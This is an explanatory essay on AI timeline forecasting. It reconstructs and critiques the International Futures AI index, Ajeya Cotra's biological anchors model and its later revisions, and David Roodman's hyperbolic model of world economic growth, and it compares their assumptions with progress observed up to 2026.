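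Choosing a real value would have been difficult because the estimates in the paper varied widely. Accenture, a consulting firm, expected AI to raise labour productivity by 11 percent in Spain and 37 percent in Sweden by 2035. One study put 47 percent of the American labour market at risk of automation, while another, which looked at the separate tasks within each job, found an average of 9 percent across rich countries. A constant elasticity would also treat a rise in the score from 1 to 2 the same as a rise from 5 to 10, because both are doublings, but nobody has shown that they matter equally to an economy.

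At first, the Pardee Center planned to keep developing its AI forecasts, according to its *Pardee Explores Methods for Forecasting Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2018 one of its researchers led a student workshop in Bengaluru, and Carnegie India's *Modeling Artificial Intelligence to Forecast the Future* (2018) records that the effects of AI were still a planned expansion.

Later descriptions of the model do not mention the AI index. *Supplemental Information*, which documents a version using 2024 United Nations population data, lists the drivers of productivity in detail. The "knowledge" drivers include research spending, openness to trade and the share of students in science and engineering, but no AI score. The new model features described in the Pardee Institute's *2024–2025 Annual Review* (2025) concern renewable energy and flows between pairs of countries. The institute's current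 overview, *IFs Methodology*, lists about ten systems, none of which is AI.

A user can still add productivity growth by hand, using a parameter that *Supplemental Information* describes. For example, they could raise growth by one percentage point a year from 2040 and see how poverty or government budgets change. But the user would have to assume the size of the increase, and the calculation would not use the AI index. Other modellers have since connected AI directly to output and emissions, including in the climate-economy model of 2026.

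### Dates from 2040 to 2090

In the Current Path, a machine with low human intelligence could appear as early as 2040. Machine IQ reaches the average human range of 90 to 110 between 2046 and 2050. It passes 144, a very high human score, around 2056 and approaches 180 in about 2090.

General AI fits awkwardly in a baseline that excludes paradigm shifts, because a machine that can do any mental task would change many of the other trends in the model. The authors presumably regarded general AI as the continuation of a trend.

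Scott and colleagues say their dates generally agree with surveys of AI researchers. This agreement is weak support for their forecast, because they chose its growth rates by judgement and could easily have chosen rates that gave other dates.

They also ran two pairs of scenarios, one varying both the speed of progress and the level machine IQ reaches by 2100, and the other varying only the speed.

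| Scenario | Pace compared with the Current Path | General AI | Superintelligence | Machine IQ around 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Path | Same | From 2040 | Near 2090 | 180 to 200 |
| Accelerated AI | About double | About 2030 | Mid-century | About 350 |
| Stalled AI | Half | About 2051 | Not by 2100 | 90 to 100 |
| Accelerated AI (2) | 50 percent faster | 2035–2038 | Around mid-century | About 180 |
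| Stalled AI (2) | 50 percent slower | Mid-2060s | Not by 2100 | About 150 |

Both stalled scenarios halve the pace of progress, yet their dates for general AI are about fourteen years apart. The Current Path takes 25 years to get from 2015 to general AI, so half the pace should take 50 years and give 2065, which matches Stalled AI (2). The other stalled scenario's date of 2051 would require progress to continue at full speed until 2029 and only then slow to half. That scenario also ends the century with less intelligent machines than Stalled AI (2). A ceiling on machine IQ could explain the lower intelligence, but not the earlier date for general AI.

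The scenarios have no probabilities. They show how far the dates move when the multipliers change, which helps users understand the model but gives little guidance on how uncertain anyone should be about the dates.

### Checking the arithmetic

The paper says that reasoning grows most slowly of the six technologies and so holds back general AI, but its figures seem to contradict this. Reasoning rises from 1 to 5 between 2015 and 2040, which requires average growth of 6.6 percent a year. Language needs only 4.4 percent a year to rise from 2 to 9 in 35 years.

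The slowdown near 10 may resolve the contradiction. Language covers the top of the scale, where growth is slow by design, while reasoning has only got halfway by 2040. The paper does not print the formula for the slowdown, but a common choice is the logistic curve, in which:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − score / 10)

A technology at 5 then grows at half its basic rate *r*, and one at 9 grows at a tenth of *r*. The following comparison uses values of *r* calculated from two points on the path.

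| Technology | Path in the forecast | Average growth | Basic rate *r* on a logistic curve | Implied score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things | 2 to 9 by 2038 | 6.8% | 15.6% | 4.1–5.8 |
| Computer vision | 3 to 9 by 2040 | 4.5% | 12.2% | 4.9–6.2 |
| Robotics, starting at 1 | 1 to 9 by 2050 | 6.5% | 12.6% | 2.0–3.1 |
| Language | 2 to 9 by 2050 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 3.2–4.4 |
| Reasoning | 1 to 5 by 2040 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 2.0–2.3 |

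In the last column, the lower number is based on constant growth and the higher one on the logistic curve. Reasoning does have the lowest basic rate on the logistic curve, so the paper's description can be right. But readers have to reconstruct the formula to find this out, even though the growth rates are the most important inputs in the exercise.

By the same calculation, the slowdown in growth delays superintelligence by roughly four decades. If reasoning kept growing at 6.6 percent, it would go from 5 to 10 by 2051. On the logistic curve it is at 9.9 in 2090, which fits the published date much better. The slowdown also conflicts with the paper's account, in which feedback from general AI leads to superintelligence. Machine IQ rises by about five points a year in the 2040s, then takes more than thirty years to gain the last 36 points to 180. Such feedback should make the curve steeper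 at that stage.

The rule also conflicts with the Current Path in a way that has no similar fix. It requires language and robotics to reach 10 before general AI arrives, but in the Current Path general AI arrives in 2040 and those two technologies reach 9 or 10 only around 2050. The reconstructed curves put language between about 6 and 8 in 2040. Applying the rule as written would delay general AI until about 2050 at the earliest. The published date apparently depends on reasoning alone, and elsewhere the paper says that general intelligence is achieved when reasoning reaches 5.

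The top of the reasoning scale is also ambiguous. In the description of the variables, a score of 10 corresponds to a machine IQ of 200, and hence to superintelligence, but in the section on starting scores it means a machine on a par with people.

Small changes to the starting scores shift the dates by many years. If reasoning had started at 2 and grown at the same 6.6 percent, it would have reached 5 in 2029, eleven years earlier. For robotics, the difference between the two printed starting scores also shifts the date by eleven years at 6.5 percent growth. A person scoring a whole field of research on a ten-point scale could easily be wrong by one point.

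Scott and colleagues remark that if they had made the forecast five to ten years earlier, every technology would have started with a score of 1. This implies that the language score had doubled, from 1 to 2, in five to ten years. If it had kept doubling at that pace, it would have reached 9 between 2026 and 2037. The vision score had tripled over the same period, and if it had kept tripling at that pace, it would have reached 9 between 2020 and 2025. They instead assumed that both would advance far more slowly than in the recent past, and that reasoning, which had stayed at 1, would start growing. They give no argument for either change.

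### The forecast in 2026

One clear benefit of dividing AI into six technologies is that each can be scored separately. About eleven years of the forecast have now passed.

**Language** advanced much faster than expected. In 2017 Scott and colleagues called machines with a full range of language abilities a distant dream. They cited the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best entry in 2016 scored 58 percent, little better than guessing. Chatbots now discuss almost any subject, and they roughly meet the paper's 95 percent standard for transcribing and translating widely spoken languages. This puts language close to a 10, whereas the forecast implied a score of about 3 or 4 for 2026.

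**Reasoning** was expected to develop last, but in mathematics it has been among the first abilities to develop. The only use of machine reasoning that the paper could cite was checking and formalising proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. AI has also found new methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.

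On this evidence, a score of 2 for reasoning would be far too low, but a 10 would be hard to defend. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives the system feedback on each attempt. Decisions about a business or a family can rarely be checked this way. The paper also requires a sense of purpose for a 10 but offers no test for it. A single score for reasoning, planning and decision-making averages abilities that have developed at very different speeds.

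**Vision** has improved a great deal. Current models can describe a photograph, read handwriting and answer questions about a chart. But they still make errors that a person would not, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, and researchers can mislead them with small changes to an image. A score of 10 in the paper means vision that is not easily fooled. Vision is probably above the 5 or 6 the forecast implied for 2026, but short of human reliability.

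**Robotics** has stayed closest to the forecast. Scott and colleagues mentioned a 2016 contest in which the winning robot made errors about 16 percent of the time when stocking warehouse shelves. Amazon, which held the contest, had deployed a million robots in its warehouses by 2025, but most of them carry shelves or sort parcels in buildings designed for them. Robots that can do unfamiliar jobs in an ordinary house are still at an early stage. The implied score of 2 or 3 out of 10 looks about right, perhaps slightly low.

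Machine learning is harder to place on the paper's scale. Models can now learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, as a person might. But training them takes more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and a 10 requires learning from far less data.

The Internet of Things, which Scott and colleagues expected to lead, is still far from a score of 10. Fully smart cities are not the norm anywhere, and privacy disputes continue. Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but they rely mainly on their own sensors and maps rather than the instrumented roads that Scott and colleagues imagined. The forecast allows another twelve years, so it has not failed yet.

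AI capabilities have not matured in the order Scott and colleagues expected, which was connected devices and vision first, then language and robotics, and full reasoning last. Language came first, followed by mathematical reasoning, while dependable vision and general physical skill are still behind. Moravec's 1988 observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than intelligence tests would have been a better guide.

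One reason for the mistake is the index's "bottom-up" assumption that general intelligence requires mature narrow technologies. Developers built large language models without first having capable robots or smart cities. They trained the models on enormous amounts of text, then improved their reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and strengthens those that succeed. The paper describes reinforcement learning and its success at the board game Go, but in its index each of the six technologies grows at its own rate, so progress in one technique cannot raise several scores at once.

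The two versions of the rule for general AI now give results further apart than they did in 2017. General AI has already arrived, at least fourteen years ahead of the Current Path, if only reasoning matters and mathematical ability is enough to earn a 5. The other version requires the other five technologies all to reach 10, which still depends on progress in household robots and on cities installing sensors in their roads.

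## Counting computation: the biological anchors model, 2020

Scott and colleagues had no equation linking their scores to computing power. Three years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast almost entirely on computing power in her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Its core is the threshold formula, applied to the training of transformative AI (TAI). Cotra treated the threshold as a probability distribution and took its plausible values from biology. Moravec and Kurzweil had used the brain only to estimate the computation needed to run a mind, which is far less than training one requires.

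In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra used the common definition of "transformative", a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The model estimates the year when a developer could first afford the training run. Building the system could take longer, and Cotra did not try to model events, such as a ban, that might halt AI research.

### The cost of training a brain-sized network

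Most of the forecast is based on a hypothetical neural network about as powerful as a human brain. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. She measured the model's computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to do what a person does in one second.

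Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values that a network adjusts during training. A typical network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second should be enough to match human speed, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

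The cost of training then follows from one equation:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α are constants that describe how much more training data a larger network needs. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months. But the length of a job is a poor guide to the horizon. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but Cotra thought the horizon for learning to handle one would be much shorter, because most of the learning is in producing sensible English and most replies depend only on what the customer has just said.

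Suppose training takes 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback. With a horizon of one second, training requires 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of one day, about 10⁵ seconds, it requires 10³⁵ FLOP, and with a horizon of one year, about 3 × 10³⁷. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

### Six anchors and their weights

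Cotra split the brain-sized network into three cases by horizon and added three anchors that use biology in other ways.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | About 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
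| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since they first evolved | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |

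The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had already taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model was nowhere near transformative, so Cotra raised the estimate by several factors of ten. The increase was clearly right, since the largest training runs have now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the unadjusted figure, without accelerating growth tenfold.

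The evolution anchor multiplies a rough estimate of the computation done by all living nervous systems, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, by about a billion years. Most of that computation took place in tiny worms. Cotra meant the anchor as roughly an upper limit, reasoning that a search as large as evolution's has produced intelligence at least once. But it is not a strict limit, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

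The genome anchor, one of the model's six, assumes a training process with the same structure as evolution, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The genome is under a billion bytes, so the network has few parameters to learn, but it gets feedback only about once a generation.

The first three rows, the anchors that require the least computation, carry 35 percent of the weight, and about half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50 percent. The median is therefore around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP, eleven or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 used.

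### Three trends

Cotra assumed that three trends would close this gap.

**Hardware price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. This amount would double every two and a half years, but would grow at most about two-million-fold by 2100.

The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of American GDP, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

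**Algorithmic efficiency.** The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The total gain had a limit, which ranged from tenfold to 100,000-fold.

Without the limits, effective compute growing 3.6-fold every year would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in ln(10¹²) / ln(3.6) = 27.6 / 1.28 = 21.6 years. Starting in 2020, that would be around 2042, a decade before Cotra's published median. An approximate reconstruction from her settings, with algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, shows where the extra time comes from.

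| Period | What happens to spending | Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | Jumps from a few million dollars to $1 billion | 5.5-fold | 3.7 |
| 2025–2042 | Doubles every two years | 2.4-fold | 6.5 |
| From 2042 | Grows with GDP | 1.8-fold | The last 1.8, by about 2049 |

Once spending reaches its limit, each further tenfold increase takes about four years instead of two and a half. The effect is small at the median but large for the anchors whose thresholds are thousands or millions of times higher. The limits on algorithmic gains, which the reconstruction leaves out, delay the dates a little more.

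### From 2052 to 2040

The model gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra herself summarized the forecast as about 15 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2050. The model left about a 20 percent chance that transformative AI would still be unaffordable in 2100. Half of that is the probability she reserved for all six anchors being too low, and the rest comes mainly from the chance that training would require long-horizon or evolution-sized runs that would still be too expensive.

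In 2022 Cotra revised her personal probability of transformative AI to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by about 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. She had previously pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. Programming also seemed possible to learn with short horizons, so she gave more weight to the anchors that require less computation.

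Another reason was that Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that error alone equals about two and a half years of growth. She said that most of the changes came from thinking and talking about the question rather than from events. None of them directly corrected the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the biggest problem.

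### Assumed and observed growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that kept a threshold like Cotra's and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compared the model's growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The table adds Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, converted from her doubling and halving times. Davidson's hardware figure is his total divided by the other factors.

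| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | About 1.05 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Training computation | 1.9 | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2.5 | About 12 |

Developers have also been running their chips for longer on each model, a source of growth that neither Cotra nor Davidson included.

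Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on Crox's work but uses somewhat different totals. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that the actual rate was 10.7-fold. The choice of totals matters for the slow rates but hardly for the fast ones.

| Constant yearly growth | Years to close twelve orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
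|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 2031 |

The largest error on both sets of figures is in algorithmic efficiency, though on Crox's figures the error in training computation is nearly as large. Cotra's forecast of computation was better than it looks in the table, which leaves out the rapid rise in spending she expected before 2025. Under her settings, a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be affordable in 2025, and the largest real runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by about then. Few people in 2020 expected anyone to spend that much.

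Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She argued that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but could not yet aim at a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

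A halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold growth a year. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap between Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch AI's 3 came from the AlexNet data, and her adjustment added the other third. Matching a 2012 image classifier is an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the possible savings. Gains at the frontier have been much larger, consistent with the later finding that gains depend on the scale of training. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

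In Crox's calculations, the new, faster growth rates alone move full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander implies. Also lowering the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, brings the date to late 2028. Crox's separate scenarios range from 2026 to 2035 and average 2030.

The lower threshold depends on Crox's judgement. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He extended Davidson's curve from there, on which going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. The 2.5 percent is as hard to check as the starting scores in International Futures, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was defensible. His conservative scenario, which assumes 1 percent, a wider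 gap and slower growth, reaches full automation around 2035.

Spending limits also remain. Crox expects training computation to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, when a single company's data centres for frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, a level from which much faster growth would require dramatic changes in the economy. Algorithmic progress might not make up for a slowdown in computation, because the two slow together in the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Cotra's model also had fast growth followed by slow growth, but the slowdown came in the early 2040s.

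### Do the anchors constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He wrote that the computation brains or evolution used is very weak evidence of how much an artificial mind will need, because engineers will build it differently. He expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, much as more engine power would not have produced an airliner in 1900 without better knowledge of how to build one. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he added, researchers had thirty years to find better ones.

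Holden Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make, such as that transformative AI must resemble a brain. He also wrote, in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for setting rough limits. If simply enlarging known kinds of network would work at some affordable size, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Someone with separate reasons to expect AI sooner would find nothing in the report to change their mind. Yudkowsky replied that readers would give a long, careful report more authority than it deserved, whatever its caveats.

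A median in the 2050s now looks much too late, and Yudkowsky expected the error to be in that direction. So far he has been wrong about the mechanism, because no new approach has replaced deep learning, and developers reached today's abilities mostly by scaling it up and refining it. Karnofsky's reading of the report has held up better than the median, although many people who quoted the report treated 2052 as a prediction.

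Alexander defended the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. Critics of his essay answered that averaging reduces error only if the estimates have some connection to the truth. An estimate that depends on worms and another that ignores how machines learn may balance each other by luck.

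Treating the threshold as fixed is also a problem. Since 2024 developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computation after training. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on most tests although it probably took less computation to train. A count of training FLOP leaves out this trade-off. Alexander considers it minor next to twelve orders of magnitude, which is fair for a forecast made in 2020, but it matters much more when only a few orders of magnitude remain.

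Because the biological anchors model fixes the size of the network, a more efficient way of training can push its forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been training their models on too little data for their size. Cotra counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later, since a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need more data than she had assumed. Yet the finding let developers build better models for the same money, which shows that the biological anchors model relies too heavily on the size of the brain.

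Cotra's horizon is the experience needed for one piece of feedback during training, while the evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete after training. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds, and far longer ones, without being transformative. This is questionable because it treats the horizon as task length. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and with some further training they can finish tasks that take a person hours. If anything, this supports the anchors that require less compute.

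David Schneider-Joseph found a different weakness, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated how much less efficient than a brain an artificial network would be by comparing other human-made devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She used the result as the starting point for a trend in which algorithms improve every year, but most of the comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

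A tenfold error in *F* also makes the network ten times larger, which increases the data it needs. If α is 0.8, close to Cotra's central value, the total changes by a factor of about 63. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would take about four and a half years to cover that difference, while 12-fold growth would take less than two.

### A complicated model with a few important inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist had a simpler objection, that the model, for all its detail, mostly restates an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford enough computation to reach almost any threshold. Alexander replied that every forecast has such background assumptions, and that working out the date they imply is still useful.

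Cheaper hardware contributed less to growth than either spending or algorithms. But nostalgebraist had also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. That complaint has held up very well. She devoted most of the report to the threshold, where a tenfold error moves the date by about two and a half years at her growth rates, while replacing 2.5-fold annual growth with 12-fold growth moves it by nineteen years.

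Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, explained that the report's stated uncertainty did not reflect this because Cotra used a wide distribution for the threshold but a single path for each of the three trends. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he argued for assuming faster algorithmic progress and giving the evolution anchor much less weight. He thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040.

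Using fixed values can hide the chance of an early date. If the gap is exactly twelve orders of magnitude, a forecaster who is sure of 3.6-fold growth will give no chance to a date before 2041. One who considers 2.5, 3.6 and 10.7 equally likely will have almost the same median but give a one-in-three chance to 2032. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters' medians by early 2026.

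Wider distributions would have allowed for later dates too. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the same objection to single values but considered the hardware forecast too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned skilled forecasters in 2022, and they also disagreed substantially with Cotra on all three trends. Given this disagreement, the model should have used a distribution for each growth rate instead of a single number.

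Later models have kept effective compute but moved away from biology. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE still start from Cotra's method for estimating the computation threshold. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead sets the threshold for an AI that replaces human programmers by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that existing systems can complete. This threshold can therefore change with each new measurement, which was hardly possible with an estimate based on the brain.

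## Forecasting without technical detail: growth curves and base rates, 2020 to 2021

Cotra's forecast relied on estimates about brains, neural networks and training runs. Two of Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy used almost no such detail in their forecasts, which also reach 2100. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a curve to 12,000 years of economic output. In 2021 Tom Davidson, who later built the model with a research feedback loop, treated AI as one ambitious research project among many and asked how often such projects succeed.

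Both took what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the outside view. Suppose a company promises a working crew of robot builders within two years. A forecaster taking the inside view would examine the robots, while one taking the outside view would pick a reference class, such as earlier promises of new construction machines, and use its base rate, the share of those machines that arrived on time. Choosing the class is the difficult part, and AI has no obvious one.

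### Growth that speeds up with size

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output has doubled faster as it has grown, with early doublings taking millennia and the latest taking 19 years. Under exponential growth, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

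The simplest equation with this property is:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

*Y* is gross world product, *s* sets the overall pace and *B* is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of *sY^B*, which is constant if *B* is zero and rises as the economy gets bigger if *B* is positive.

To find out where this leads, define a new quantity X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy expands. By the chain rule:

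dX/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) × sY^(1+B) = −sB

*X* therefore falls by the same amount every year. It starts at Y0^(−B), where *Y0* is today's output, and reaches zero after a finite time:

years to blow-up = Y0^(−B) / (sB)

When *X* is zero, *Y* is infinite. The technical paper behind the forecast, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives preferred values of 0.000147 for *s* and 0.552 for *B*, with output in billions of dollars. Output in 2019 was 73,640 billion, and 73,640 to the power 0.552 is about 486, so the growth rate on the curve is 7.1 percent. Output on the curve becomes infinite 25 years later, in 2044. The first doubling takes about 8.1 years, the next 5.5 and the one after that 3.8. Infinitely many doublings fit into 25 years because each takes 68 percent as long as the one before.

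The economic reason for expecting such a curve is that many people can use an idea at once. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. If people then reinvest at the same rate, each input gains four units instead of one and triples from two to six, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow avoids this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model.

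### Adding chance to history

A smooth curve has no room for plagues or lucky inventions. Roodman therefore added a random term:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW

The term with δ allows for slow depreciation. *dW* is a random shock, drawn anew at every instant, and σ sets its size. Shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In a simulated history, the wheel might arrive a thousand years early or never.

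Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed history most probable. Histories simulated from 10,000 BCE have a median blow-up date of 1527. Those started from actual output in 2019 have a median of 2047, three years later than on the smooth curve.

The 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 16 years around 2047 covers only the uncertainty about the median. The simulated histories also differ from each other, and with the parameters fixed at their best estimates, Roodman's formulas put 90 percent of the blow-ups between about 2039 and 2059. The chance that output never blows up is around 1 in 10⁶⁹. Nobody should be that confident about the world economy, and the figure leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong.

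### Old data and a recent slowdown

The ancient figures are very rough. Historians have some censuses from Rome and China, but for most early dates they infer population from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Roodman assumed subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and interpolated incomes between the few later dates that have estimates.

Revising the historical figures moved Roodman's median by only a few years. Cutting the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, moved it from 2047 to 2050, and raising them by corresponding factors moved it to 2043. Changing which observations were included had a larger effect. Adding data back to 1 million BCE, or using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, gave medians from 2041 to 2073.

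The recent slowdown is a bigger problem. The table below compares growth on the fitted curve, ignoring chance and depreciation, with growth calculated from Roodman's data. Both are continuously compounded annual rates.

| Period | Growth on the curve at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
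| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth was well above the curve from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s and has been below it since the 1980s. In 2019 it was 2.9 percent, compared with 7.1 percent on the curve. Roodman found the same pattern when he fitted the model only to the data before each date and compared its simulations with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and all four observations since 1990 were low.

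The slowdown also makes the forecast date later. With data only up to 2000, the median blow-up date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

A forecaster who looked only at recent decades would predict much slower growth. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fits World Bank data with a growth rate that settles at about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, world output would reach $500 trillion around 2097, compared with 2037 on Roodman's power-law curve.

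### One curve for every era?

Similar curves have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

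The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, for most of the past million years, the human population grew faster as it got larger. Readers commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that this relationship stopped holding once people no longer had more children as their incomes rose. They did not find this puzzling, because models of early growth usually stop working at some point.

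Davidson gave a fuller explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. As long as more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas, growth could accelerate. This loop broke once richer families began having fewer children. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this account explains both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies.

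This is a stronger objection than the slowdown alone because it gives a reason for the slowdown to last. It also suggests that the slowdown could end if machines that do research took the place of the missing people, which is how later growth models include AI.

### What Roodman made of infinity

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He thinks a model that predicts infinity has left the range of conditions in which it works, and that some factor it leaves out has become important. He suggests three such factors. New ideas take time to spread, while calculus treats them as arriving in infinitely small steps with instant effect. People also change how much they invest and consume when circumstances change, and production uses up energy and natural resources.

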